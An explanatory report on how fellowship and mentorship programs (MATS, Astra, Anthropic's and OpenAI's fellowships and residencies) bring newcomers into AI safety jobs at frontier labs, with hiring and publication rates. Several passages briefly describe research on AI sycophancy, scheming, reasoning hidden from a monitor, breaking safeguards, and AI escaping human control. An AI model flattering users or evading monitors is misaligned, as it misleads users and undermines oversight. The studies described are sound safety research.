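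A paper on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, is typical of the results. MATS credits one of its fellows, Meg Tong, as one of the 19 authors. Perez is the last author, and Samuel Bowman, another Anthropic researcher who mentors in MATS, is also an author. The team found that five leading AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. To find the cause, they examined the human ratings used to train such assistants. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched their own views, and they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Models trained to imitate human preferences made the same mistake. For a newcomer, a project like this means working closely with several lab employees.

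Valentine, who was in the summer 2023 round, says in MATS's *Dan Valentine* that Perez advised his group on direction and spent a lot of time discussing the research. Perez also helped them get access to more models and a larger computing budget, and introduced them to people who in some cases became collaborators. Many academics can give good advice, but the models, computing budget and introductions are harder to get without somebody at a lab. Valentine now works at Anthropic on alignment, including scalable oversight, one of the topics Perez offered his fellows.

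### Neel Nanda

Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. He has supervised more fellows than most mentors, and he has turned the hardest selection process into a kind of training course.

In his 2025 call, Nanda asked applicants to start by researching an interpretability problem of their choice for about 12 hours, and no more than 20, and to send him a write-up of what they had learned. He allowed two extra hours for a summary. His ideal application teaches him something new. He strongly recommended using language models because he wanted to see how well applicants would do with the tools they would really have. MATS itself forbids using them in applications unless a particular test permits it.

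About 32 people then entered a five-week online phase with a stipend. They spent three weeks preparing part time, then two on a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda took the eight or so with the best sprint projects into the 12-week program in Berkeley. He had used an earlier version of the sprint to help decide admissions in winter 2023–24, according to MATS. The process now begins well before everyone else's. For summer 2026, DMANET's mailing-list notice *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) listed a deadline of December 23, 2025 and a February 2 start for the online phase. The main program began in June.

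Nanda demands so much work because he wants the most promising people, not those who look best on paper. Five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability, which is some evidence that he finds them. He admits that the assessment is still "super noisy" and that the competition in the online phase is stressful for some participants. The online phase also works badly for anyone with a full-time job. People he does not take can still benefit. In that summer's round, five of them found other MATS mentors through the online phase, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

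Those who get through also work in pairs, and each pair meets Nanda once a week for an hour and a half. That is not much supervision, but all his recent fellows have produced a paper at a top conference. His explanation is that fellows can code and run experiments themselves but lack "research taste", such as knowing which problem to choose, when to give it up, and which experiment would settle a question. Taste takes years to acquire because feedback is slow, but an experienced person can apply it in minutes, so Nanda can use his to guide fellows while they develop their own.

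The projects have changed with his opinions. MATS's *Neel Nanda* describes him as increasingly pessimistic since mid-2024 about fully reverse-engineering a model. His fellows are now more likely to study why a model did something worrying, or to use interpretability for practical purposes such as detecting deception. He is happy for them to read the model's written reasoning instead of examining its internals if that works better.

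Nanda's figures are the closest public data to a lab placement rate for a single mentor. By 2025 he had mentored about 50 junior researchers, and seven of them (about 14%) were doing interpretability research at frontier labs. Two more led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, presumably including Bloom, its head of model transparency.

The 14% needs a few adjustments before anyone uses it to estimate their own chances. It leaves out alumni who do other kinds of safety work at a lab, and some of the 50 had probably finished too recently to have found a job, so the eventual share may be higher. But an applicant's odds are much worse than a fellow's, because most people who reach even the online phase never become fellows. Some of the seven were also strong before they started. Conmy had written several good interpretability papers before working with Nanda, who says that such people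 tell him he "still added a fair amount of value". By that account, Nanda improved Conmy's work, which is a smaller contribution than making his career possible.

Conmy, who came up through Nanda's mentorship, now leads Google DeepMind's Applied Interpretability team under Nanda and has his own MATS stream. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, he tells applicants that he will interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with. The sprint therefore supplies candidates to two Google DeepMind mentors.

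Gurnee's route was longer. In the winter 2022–23 round, he worked under Nanda on how to separate the concepts that a model stores on top of one another. He then returned to MIT to finish his doctorate, where he worked with fellows from later MATS rounds, before joining Anthropic's interpretability team.

### The Anthropic stream

According to MATS's *Anthropic*, eleven Anthropic researchers now share a single MATS stream in the San Francisco Bay Area, and all of them consider everyone who applies. They include Perez; Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare; and Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal basis of things like introspection. They are generally looking for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly."

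Fellows choose projects after they arrive. Anthropic starts with a pitch session where researchers present work they would like to supervise, and fellows can pitch ideas too. Fellows then have about a week to test whether projects look feasible before they submit their preferences, and they receive their assignments in the second week. The researcher who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, and other researchers may join as co-mentors.

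The summer 2026 version, which MATS called the "megastream", was even wider. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects at the session Anthropic ran. Fellows met their project mentors weekly, and on some projects they also met each other daily. The primary mentor had the final say on the main decisions.

The arrangement makes practical sense because MATS has grown from 15 mentors in summer 2023 to about 100 in summer 2026. Many of them can presumably take on only one project and would struggle to run a selection process like Nanda's. The arrangement also means that fellows meet many more possible employers in their first week than Treutlein or Valentine did.

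Some mentors have worked at more than one lab, which gives their fellows more contacts. Nicholas Carlini came to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, Stephen McAleer from OpenAI, and Fabien Roger from Redwood. Their former colleagues would presumably still value a reference from them.

MATS says that people in this stream often find a place to do safety research long term, such as Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI, but it doesn't say how often. Even a full list of alumni would be harder to interpret than the table above, because a fellow in a shared stream may have two or three mentors and have met a dozen more. There is less evidence about OpenAI. Its researchers do mentor, but none of the alumni on MATS's home page mentions having had an OpenAI mentor.

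### How Google DeepMind recruits through MATS

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have mentored in MATS for years. MATS listed both Nanda and Victoria Krakovna, who works on the company's AGI Safety & Alignment team, as mentors for the winter 2022–23 round. Besides Nanda's and Conmy's interpretability streams, there is now a joint stream in London on scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals that its developers did not intend. MATS's *Google DeepMind* lists Krakovna as a mentor and gives more than twenty example projects, such as testing whether a model can reason in ways a monitor cannot read, or trying to break an existing safeguard to find out how well it holds.

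Besides being fast, fellows in the stream should be able to write clear code and navigate a large codebase that somebody else wrote. They should know how to train models, design sound experiments and explain results. They should also understand the field's main ideas well enough to see how a project contributes to safety. They need basic competence in all of these areas but don't have to excel in every one. The mentors also want people who intend to dedicate their careers to making advanced AI go well. With small changes, these requirements could be used to advertise a permanent job on the team, so the mentors probably have future colleagues partly in mind.

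Project selection resembles Anthropic's, with more central planning. Shortly before the program starts, the mentors circulate a list of projects, each with a primary mentor. Fellows read about the projects, ask questions, rank their favorites, and state any preferences about teammates and mentors. The organizers then look for the allocation that satisfies the most preferences. Fellows work in teams of two or three and make most of the day-to-day decisions themselves. An earlier Google DeepMind stream had a similar structure. In MATS's *David Lindner*, its mentor warned applicants not to expect to work on their own research ideas.

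It is less clear whether Google DeepMind has its own safety fellowship, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Constellation says the responsibilities of its one team supporting research programs include the Astra Fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship, but it lists no Google DeepMind program. This is weak evidence, since Google DeepMind's MATS mentors are largely in London and the company would have little reason to choose a partner in Berkeley. Its safety researchers do put a good deal of effort into MATS, and at least one of them, Conmy, leads a team at Google DeepMind after working with a MATS mentor.

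### The Astra Fellowship

Constellation, the research center in Berkeley, opened applications for the Astra Fellowship in autumn 2023. It planned for about 20 fellows to work with experienced advisers from January 8 to April 1, 2024. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* later gave the dates as January 4 to March 15, with some flexibility at both ends. Fellows received housing in Berkeley and a $15,000 grant for ten weeks. The grant came from AI Safety Support, an Australian charity.

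Hubinger, Perez, Shlegeris and Owain Evans, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mentored in both Astra and MATS that winter. Anyone hoping to work with Hubinger or Perez at Anthropic could apply to both programs. The mentors who were only in Astra included Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo from OpenAI's governance team, and others from Open Philanthropy and METR. MATS had no governance mentors in that round, so Astra was the obvious choice for people interested in policy.

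One reader of the announcement objected that most of the advisers worked on interpretability or on testing models, or shared the outlook of Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Others agreed and wanted more advisers who studied the mathematical foundations of agency. The description was fair, although there were few such researchers to invite. Lab mentors bring their labs' research interests with them, so a program that relies on them will mostly train people in those areas.

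Astra's reported results resemble those of MATS. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the call for the 2026 round, puts more than 80% of the first cohort in full-time AI safety roles. An earlier notice, *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*, says 80% found such roles after the program. With about 20 fellows, either figure means around 16 people. Constellation names seven of their employers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood, METR, and the American and British government institutes that test AI. If each employs at least one of the 16, the three frontier labs together employ between 3 and 12. Constellation could easily narrow that range but unfortunately has not. The rate also covers only the first cohort, which finished more than two years before the 2026 call.

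The few named alumni went in different directions. Felix Binder moved from cognitive science into AI safety and is now a research scientist at Meta. Constellation quotes him as saying that he would probably not be where he is without Astra and the community around it. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Kokotajlo, who came from OpenAI. Constellation says the scenario they began writing during the fellowship became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might escape human control and a public warning about companies like OpenAI.

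Constellation was helping people into the labs well before Astra. It helped run two training programs, a machine-learning bootcamp called MLAB and a month of interpretability research called REMIX. By late 2023, more than 15 of their participants worked on AI safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or one of several nonprofits and funders. Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, thought MLAB was probably the most important thing he had done to gain the skills for his job. Constellation also had a program for visitors with their own research, and Erik Jenner, now at Google DeepMind, credits it with helping to refine his views.

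People in the field had also influenced Perez before he began sending fellows into it. He has said that long conversations at Constellation led him to see existential risk from AI as a serious possibility, and that people he met there gave him new research directions, including model organisms.

Astra's current round lasts from September 2026 to February 2027 and pays $8,400 a month, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants to the empirical stream go through an initial screening, a coding test, a reference check, work tests and an interview. They need at least two referees, and Constellation encourages them to include someone from its own network. This must help people who already know the Berkeley researchers, and it is almost the opposite of Nanda's approach. Constellation also employs staff to help fellows find full-time work afterwards. The round nearly coincides with OpenAI's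 first Safety Fellowship.

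## The Anthropic Fellows Program

Perez, Carlini and Lindsey, who mentor in the Anthropic stream of MATS, also supervise fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which the company funds itself. Anthropic announced the program in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and says more than 200 had taken part by October 2026. Because Anthropic both supervises the fellows and decides whom to hire, it can count exactly how many fellows it hires. It has published several percentages since late 2025, but these measure different things, and the earliest probably describes only about five people.

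### From the pilot to the present program

Anthropic designed the pilot mainly for mid-career engineers and researchers who wanted to move into AI safety, although anyone could apply. Applications were due by January 20, 2025, and the company planned to match fellows with mentors in March. It wanted every fellow to produce a safety paper as first or joint first author within six months. Fellows would have weekly research meetings and talk to their mentors on Slack in between. They would visit Anthropic's offices in San Francisco or London but work in separate spaces shared with other safety researchers.

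Anthropic did not guarantee fellows a job, but it mentioned that several of its employees had started as outside collaborators, which suggested that fellows could be hired.

The program has since become shorter and much better paid.

| Round | Length | Weekly stipend | Monthly research budget per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2025 | 6 months | $2,100 | About $10,000 |
| Late 2025 | 2 months, with a possible 4 more | $2,100 | About $15,000 |
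| From May and July 2026 | 4 months, with a possible extension | $3,850 | About $15,000 |
| From January 2027 | 4 months, with a possible extension | $4,615 | About $15,000 |

Anthropic raised the research budget before the stipend. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellowship Offers $2,100 Weekly Stipend and $15K Compute Budget* (2025), Anthropic was already offering the larger research budget on July 29, 2025, when the stipend was still at its original level. The stipend then rose by 83% to $3,850 a week for the 2026 rounds, and by another 20% for January 2027. The January 2027 figure comes from Anthropic's advertisement for economics and policy fellows. Safety fellows will probably get the same amount, since safety, security and economics fellows all received the same stipend in 2026.

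At the new rate, a fellow earns about $80,000 in four months, whereas pilot fellows earned about $55,000 in six. The new rate is about $20,000 a month, more than the $18,300 a month OpenAI advertised for its 2026 residents, although the residents also received equity. MATS pays much less but provides housing and food.

The two-month fellowship in late 2025 worked as a trial period. Fellows could stay for another four months depending on their performance and progress, and the person running the program had to devise criteria for deciding who stayed. Since 2026, every fellow has had four months from the start. Fellows now have more time before anyone decides whether to keep them, but less overall than the six months that fellows with an extension had under the earlier format.

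### Who gets in

Applicants submit references, take technical tests, and go through interviews and a research discussion. Fluency in Python is the main technical requirement. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or previous machine-learning experience, and successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

The program is very hard to enter. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026), a guide for people outside the usual hiring channels, gives an acceptance rate of about 1.6% from more than 2,000 applications. This figure is second-hand, taken from a roadmap posted on LessWrong in May 2026, and it is unclear which round it describes. If the figure is right, Anthropic accepted about 32 people, at least twice as many as it had planned for the pilot. The roadmap gives acceptance rates of about 3–10% for other selective full-time programs.

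Fellows also need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and they must live in that country during the program. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, although it does for many full-time employees. The rule probably excludes quite a few people whom the safety teams would be glad to hire, and whose visas Anthropic might sponsor if it hired them directly.

The program may also be attracting younger people. The pilot targeted mid-career professionals, but in September 2026 USC Viterbi recommended the fellowship to recent graduates and students graduating in December. A single university notice is weak evidence of who gets in, but Anthropic has since created a separate program for senior people, which would be less necessary if the fellowship were reaching them.

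### How fellows choose and carry out a project

Anthropic's researchers propose the projects. Staff collect the proposals, ask for feedback and select the best. Mentors then pitch their ideas to the fellows, and each fellow chooses a project and shapes it with the mentor. The Anthropic stream in MATS works much the same way.

This procedure keeps fellows close to the company's priorities. Anthropic told applicants to the economics and policy track that it wanted people who could contribute to a team's priorities without needing to pursue an existing agenda of their own. Someone with an unusual research idea would probably be happier in a program that gives fellows more independence. But being given a well-chosen project helps a newcomer to the field considerably, because choosing one is among the hardest parts of research.

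Fellows mostly use tools that are also available to outsiders, so they can publish their experiments without revealing much about Anthropic's own systems, and other researchers can try to repeat the experiments. This is a drawback for Anthropic as an employer, because a mentor learns a lot about how a fellow thinks but presumably much less about how that person would cope with the company's internal code.

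Over four months, the research budget comes to about $60,000 per fellow. In the pilot, fellows shared a single pool of money, which also covered human data, such as paying people to rate a model's answers. A fellow with an expensive project could presumably use more than an equal share. In 2026, fellows could work remotely or use workspaces in Berkeley or London, where mentors visited them. The advertisement for January 2027 economics fellows lists a workspace in San Francisco instead.

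Nina Panickssery did MATS under Hubinger in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. She was listed as a potential mentor for the May and July 2026 rounds of the Fellows Program, along with Perez, Carlini, Samuel Bowman and Kyle Fish.

### Two projects from the program

Alex Cloud and Minh Le were the fellows who worked on "subliminal learning", in which one model's preference for owls passed to another through lists of numbers. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who had earlier mentored in both MATS and Astra. The paper appeared in July 2025, about four months after the first fellows started and before Anthropic invited applications for the second round, so Cloud and Le must have been in the first cohort. Anthropic still uses the result to advertise the program more than a year later.

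The result is also useful to a lab, because developers often train a new model on text from another model, and filtering that text may not remove a harmful tendency.

Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on open-source tools for studying circuits under Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. A circuit is, roughly, a set of connected steps inside a model that leads to a particular output. The tools draw an attribution graph, which shows some of these steps. A researcher can then hypothesize what one internal feature does, change its value, and see whether the output changes as expected. This test matters because the graph alone could give a plausible but wrong account of the model.

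Hanna and Piotrowski's project helped people outside Anthropic more directly than a paper would have, because anyone can use its tools to trace circuits in supported models and add notes to the graphs. Anthropic also benefits if outsiders adopt the methods its interpretability team works on, since some of those people may later apply for jobs there.

Anthropic names the fellows and mentors on both projects in its recruitment advertisements, but not the fellows' later employers. The projects therefore show how a newcomer could go from applying to producing a well-known result within months, but not whether the result led to a job. Evidence about hiring has to come from the company's overall figures.

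### How many fellows Anthropic hired

Anthropic has published four main figures on hiring. Two are conversion rates and two are offer rates.

| Date | Figure | Which fellows | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40% | First cohort | Joined Anthropic full time |
| By January 2026 | Over 40% | "Previous cohorts" | Received a full-time offer |
| May 2026 | 25–50% | "Previous cohorts" | Received a full-time offer |
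| By October 2026 | Over 35% | "Past cohorts" | Joined Anthropic full time to work on AI safety |

The December 2025 figure comes from a company social media post reported in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 people, 40% means four to six joined Anthropic. The company has announced only the planned size, so the actual number of hires could be slightly outside that range. One more or one fewer hire would change the rate by seven to ten percentage points. The first cohort's result was encouraging, but later applicants couldn't infer much from it about their own chances.

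The offer rate of over 40% probably describes largely the same people. Anthropic used it in advertisements with a deadline of January 12, 2026. By then the first cohort had been finished for about four months, and the second had had little time to receive offers. If so, nearly everyone who received an offer accepted it, because the conversion rate was already 40%. The two figures could differ by one person, or by nobody if Anthropic had rounded the first.

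By May 2026 Anthropic (2026) had replaced "over 40%" with a range of 25–50%. This presumably means that about a quarter of fellows received offers in the least successful cohort and about half in the most successful. The average need not be in the middle of the range, because the cohorts may have differed a lot in size. The range is more useful than the earlier figure to someone deciding whether to leave a job for four months, because it shows how much the odds have varied. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) repeated the range in June on the technology site Built In.

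The figure from autumn 2026 is the most informative of the four. It covers several cohorts, leaves out people who declined an offer, and counts only those who joined Anthropic to work on safety. It is lower than the first cohort's 40%, but that figure counted full-time jobs of any kind. If just one person in the first cohort had joined a team outside safety, that cohort's safety conversion rate would have been between 30% and about 33%. The safety conversion rate may well have stayed level while the program grew more than tenfold, which would be a better result than the original 40%.

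The 35% covers only past cohorts, while the 200 includes everyone who has taken part, so multiplying them to get 70 would overstate the number of fellows who now work on safety at Anthropic. Fellows who started on July 20, 2026 were still in the four-month program in October, and Rumage reported that another cohort would start in late September or October. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these cohorts. If they included 40 of the 200 fellows, 35% of the rest would be 56 people; if they included 80, it would be 42.

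Either number would still be at least seven times the hires from the first cohort. Some fellows who had finished by October may have been waiting for an answer, so the final rate for their cohorts could be higher.

Anthropic also says it has "supported many more fellows" to work full time on safety at other organisations. This could mean that more fellows went elsewhere than joined Anthropic, or only that many did. The percentage of fellows who took such jobs elsewhere would settle the question, which matters to anyone who sees the program as a way to build up the field.

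An applicant's chance of getting a job through the program also depends on the odds of getting in. If 1.6% of applicants become fellows and 35% of fellows then join a safety team at Anthropic, about one applicant in 180 gets such a job this way. This estimate is rough because it relies on the second-hand acceptance rate. It suggests that getting into the program is by far the hardest step, and that Anthropic does most of its selection before it has seen applicants do research there.

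### How many fellows published their work

The publication figures have changed in a similar way. In December 2025, Anthropic posted that 80% of the first cohort had published their research as papers, which would be 8 to 12 people. In its advertisements for the May and July 2026 rounds, it gave the figure as over 80% for "previous cohorts". In May 2026, it attributed the same figure to "one of our earlier cohorts". The correction suggests that the figure had described the first cohort all along, or at least that later cohorts had not matched it.

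By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting instead that over 65% of all fellows had published work from their fellowship. This wording is broader than before, because published work need not be a paper. The examples include Petri, a tool for auditing models, and the open-source circuits. All else being equal, the broader wording should have raised the share, so the fall to 65% seems worse than it did at first.

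But the 65% may also include fellows who had only just started. If 40 of the 200 were still in the program and hadn't published yet, the 130 or more who had published would make up over 81% of the remaining 160, the same as in the first cohort. Anthropic hasn't said whether it counted current fellows, so we can't tell whether the program has become less productive. A real decline wouldn't be surprising, since fellows now have four months instead of six.

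All of these figures are below the pilot's original goal of a first-authored paper from every fellow. That goal was very ambitious for people who might never have done safety research, and many doctoral students would be pleased to publish anything in their first six months.

### The hires on the Alignment Science team

These rates describe what happened to fellows, but judging how important the route is to a safety team requires knowing what share of the team's new members came through a fellowship. Anthropic came closest to giving that figure in a 2025 advertisement for someone to lead the Fellows Program. It wrote that in recent months, collaborations through the program "and similar programs" had led to a majority of its Alignment Science team's research papers and new hires.

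This is the strongest public statement any frontier lab has made about the route, but it is vague. Anthropic did not name the similar programs, though MATS must be one of them, given how many of the company's researchers mentor there. A majority could mean 51% or 95%. "Recent months" is also a short period, in which the team may have hired few people.

The Fellows Program can have supplied only a few of those hires. Its first cohort finished around September 2025 and produced perhaps four to six hires in all, some of whom may have joined other teams. Unless Alignment Science hired very few people in this period, most of those hires must have come through MATS or another outside program. The advertisement is therefore at least as much evidence for the independent programs as for Anthropic's own.

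The statement also does not cover all of Anthropic's safety work. The company has teams for interpretability, safeguards and other subjects, which may recruit differently. Alignment Science is an obvious place for fellows to end up because its researchers spend so much time mentoring. According to Anthropic, Perez now leads the team and still mentors newcomers.

Anthropic had some reason to present the program favourably, since it was trying to recruit someone to run it at a salary of $210,000 to $435,000. But the claim was about the company's own hiring, which it knew better than anyone, and a new program lead would soon have discovered a false one. The advertised duties also fit the claim and show that hiring had become a regular part of the program. Besides finding applicants and matching them with mentors, the program lead would work with the recruiting team to place successful fellows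 at Anthropic and at other safety organisations.

### From safety to AI research in general

For its first year, the program covered only safety. Anthropic then advertised a separate security fellowship for the May and July 2026 rounds. Carlini and four other potential mentors offered to supervise work on using AI to protect software, and Anthropic asked applicants to choose the fellowship that suited them better. Both offered the same stipend, and Anthropic gave the same outcome figures for both.

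Security was a small extension to the program because fellows had already worked on it. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Carlini and Alwin Peng, studied whether AI agents could attack smart contracts, programs that automatically hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The agents found weaknesses worth $4.6 million and two previously unknown flaws. The project was ordinary safety research in the sense that it was a warning about what criminals could do with the same models.

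The larger change came in spring 2026. An Anthropic advertisement for the rounds from July onwards still described a program to "accelerate AI safety research". By May 1, Anthropic was describing it as a program to "foster AI research and engineering talent" and had announced that it was expanding the program across its teams. The program now had five tracks: safety, security, reinforcement learning, machine-learning systems and performance, and economics and policy.

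Anthropic also changed its description of a good applicant. In the January advertisements, it asked for people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" who wanted to move into safety research full time. In May, it asked for people motivated by making AI safe and beneficial for society who wanted to move into "empirical AI research". Almost anyone who wants to work at Anthropic could honestly claim the second motive, but far fewer could claim the first.

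Economics and policy fellows may still do work that matters for safety. Their potential mentors include Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Suggested projects include studying how AI affects jobs, finding early warning signs that AI systems are starting to improve themselves rapidly, and assessing whether attackers or defenders gain more as models become better at hacking and biology. A fellow who did the last of these well could be valuable to a safety team or a government.

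The other two new tracks, reinforcement learning and systems and performance, are closer to capabilities work. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts, and labs rely on it to make models better at tasks such as programming. Research on systems and performance makes models faster or cheaper to train and run. Safety researchers need both kinds of skill, and some fellows in these tracks may choose safety projects. But people who want to make models more powerful can now join the program too.

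Anthropic asks candidates which of the five tracks they prefer, but considers them for all five by default. An applicant who hopes to work on oversight could therefore receive a place in reinforcement learning. They could decline and apply again later, or accept and hope to move to a safety team once they had a job. Accepting is attractive because entry is so competitive, so some people who intended to work on safety will probably end up in other work.

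The program may still be sending more people into safety than before, since the safety track remains open and a smaller share of a much larger total can be more people. But the program's size is now a less reliable measure of how many fellows move into safety jobs. The 25–50% offer rate covers all full-time jobs, so future figures will mix safety jobs with others. The conversion rate from autumn 2026 avoids this problem because it counts only safety jobs, and it would be more useful if Anthropic published it for each track.

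Two newer programs depart further from the original idea. One, Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, recruits experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law to work with the company's research teams for four months, with access to internal tools. Fellows test how well Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reasons in their fields and build environments in which to train it. This is mostly capabilities work, although AI safety is one of the subjects Anthropic wants Claude to reason about better. Fellows earn $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months. Crawford (2026) shared the call with legal academics in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic* on October 16, less than two weeks before the deadline.

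The Anthropic Residency is for professors, technical founders and very senior engineers who want to work on making AI safe and beneficial. Placements last six weeks to six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applications closed on November 22, 2026. Anthropic adapted the program from the fellowship but prefers residents to work in its San Francisco offices. Potential mentors include Perez, Hubinger and Marks. Residents get time to study on their own, because the company does not expect them to know machine learning when they arrive. It hopes each resident will be ready to continue in full-time AI research, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

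## OpenAI's residency and its Safety Fellowship

Since 2022, OpenAI has used its Residency to find capable people, not necessarily senior, who have not yet worked in AI. The program has little in common with Anthropic's residency beyond the name. It recruits for OpenAI's research teams in general, and the company has not published how many residents went into safety. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is a separate and much newer program for outside researchers. Its first round ends in February 2027, so it has no results yet.

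### Who gets into the Residency

In an August 2024 information session, which OpenAI (2025) put online the following March, the program's manager, Jackie Hehir, said her ideal candidate was a fairly established researcher in another field, such as applied mathematics, physics, neuroscience or chemistry. OpenAI had also hired professional poker players because they were good at statistics. Applicants needed no particular degree or previous job, but they had to be comfortable with advanced mathematics and very good at programming.

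The interviews tested mathematics and coding, regardless of which team a resident might join. Hehir said the standard was as high as for permanent staff, but that residents took different interviews because the usual ones would have favored people who already knew machine learning. In its advertisement for 2026, OpenAI also encouraged applications from early-stage founders, self-taught engineers and people who had done well in Olympiads or hackathons.

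Hehir tried to match each candidate to a team that suited their skills and interests. She said some people were passionate about safety and others about model architecture. But candidates could find out very little about the teams in advance, because OpenAI kept much of its research confidential even from those who had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Hart Andrin, a former resident who spoke at the same session, said he couldn't have chosen between teams before he joined because he didn't know what any of them did. Candidates could say they wanted to work on safety, but they would have had trouble judging how closely a team's work related to it.

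Residents worked closely with a mentor for the first 60 to 90 days. They began with a starter project and then took on one that mattered to the team, presenting halfway through and at the end. By then OpenAI had dropped fixed cohorts so that people could start when a team needed them. It usually had 10 to 20 residents at a time and expected to hire a little over 30 in 2024. Hehir put the research organisation at a couple of hundred people, so OpenAI was taking on roughly one resident a year for every seven researchers.

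Residents earned $210,000 a year in 2024, and OpenAI advertised $18,300 a month for 2026, about 5% more. Lazarus called this a bargain for OpenAI, given what rivals were offering experienced researchers. OpenAI also paid for visa applications, so the Residency was open to people without a work permit, whom Anthropic's fellowship excludes.

### How many residents stay

Hehir described the conversion rate as "really high" but gave no number. She said it was not 100% and that OpenAI did not want it to be, because the company was deliberately taking some risks on people. Every resident who had received a full-time offer had accepted it, so the conversion rate was the same as the offer rate. Some former residents had already become managers, and many were mentoring new residents.

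A year later, Lazarus reported in Fortune that nearly every resident who performs well receives an offer. Performance largely decides who gets one, so the share of all residents who do could be much lower. If OpenAI thought that half of its residents had performed well and hired nearly all of those, the statement would still be true. Part of Lazarus's account comes from Hehir's session, so the two sources are not independent.

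OpenAI was more cautious in its 2026 advertisement, writing that "some Residents may be considered for full-time roles", depending on their performance and business needs. Employers often write this way to avoid making promises, so the conversion rate may not have changed. But an applicant who is giving up a job or a tenure-track post should probably rely on the advertisement rather than Hehir's 2024 description.

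The only hard numbers on hiring predate the Residency. When OpenAI announced the Residency, it said that it had made more than 20 full-time hires in three years through its mentorship programs, and that these people made up one in six of its technical staff. Training newcomers was therefore already an important way for OpenAI to hire. But OpenAI did not say how many people had taken part in those programs, so the share who were hired is unknown, and the figure covers all technical work, not just safety.

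### Whether the Residency supplied the safety teams

MATS has sometimes turned people close to effective altruism into safety staff, but there is very little evidence that the Residency did, and its admission rules make it less likely. Hehir wanted people from outside machine learning and advised anyone whose main research was already on AI itself to apply for a permanent job instead. A MATS fellow with two interpretability papers would presumably have received the same advice. People who worry about AI risk often prepare for a safety career by doing this sort of research, which makes them less suitable for the Residency.

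A physicist interested in AI risk who had not yet acted on it could still have been a good candidate, though OpenAI did not select for that interest. In its 2026 advertisement, OpenAI asks for "motivation to discover AI breakthroughs and their potential benefits to humanity" and does not mention safety teams as a destination.

Andrin followed the kind of path the Residency was designed to create. He had studied mathematics and worked as a quantitative researcher at hedge funds, and after the Residency he became a research scientist on OpenAI's Frontiers team. He thought that without it he would probably have stayed in finance or returned to academic mathematics. The Residency seems to have changed his career, but there is no sign that it led him into safety work.

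Andrin's example of a typical project shows how hard it can be to sort research into safety and capabilities. He chose *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper his team had published but he had not worked on. The researchers trained a model to judge whether each step in another model's answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They could then generate many answers and pick the one the judge rated highest. This makes a system better at mathematics, which is a capability, but a reliable way to check each step of a model's reasoning could also help people supervise it. So even a complete list of residents and their projects would leave some cases open to argument.

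Jonathan Ward, who joined the Alignment team through the older Scholars and Fellows programs, said that having a mentor, using OpenAI's infrastructure and being around its researchers had helped him acquire "a research taste" and get to interesting questions much faster. Nanda gives much the same reason for mentoring MATS fellows. So OpenAI's programs could prepare someone for safety work, but Ward is a single case from before the Residency, which is too little evidence to judge how often they did.

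The people who now do safety work at OpenAI seem to have come by routes other than the Residency. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, which describes a stream in the San Francisco Bay Area, gives biographies of 18 OpenAI employees who may act as mentors, and none mentions the Residency. Several have doctorates in machine learning or a related field. Tomek Korbak and Ollie Matthews worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Sam Arnesen worked in an alignment group at New York University, and Gabriel Wu directed a student safety group at Harvard. Most of the biographies are a few sentences long, so one or two of these people may have been residents and left it out.

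Even so, some residents have probably joined a safety team. At about 30 residents a year, OpenAI would have taken more than 100 by the end of 2025, and Hehir had evidently met candidates who cared about safety. Nobody outside the company can say whether the number who joined is three or 30, though OpenAI could easily disclose it.

### The Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is much closer to the other programs that lead to safety jobs. OpenAI announced it on April 6, 2026 as a pilot to support independent research and "develop the next generation of talent". Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents, privacy, ethics and the most serious misuse. The company wanted applicants from social science, cybersecurity and human-computer interaction as well as computer science. It required references but said it valued research ability and judgment over credentials.

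Applicants had four weeks to apply, until May 3, and OpenAI promised to tell the successful ones by July 25. The fellows were due to start in mid-September. By the end of the fellowship, each was expected to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

The effective altruism movement did help to publicize this program. *Safety Fellowship*, a notice on one of the movement's opportunities boards, recommended it as a way to have a direct impact, build skills and meet people who work on AI governance. The notice doesn't show how many fellows came from the movement, because anyone could apply.

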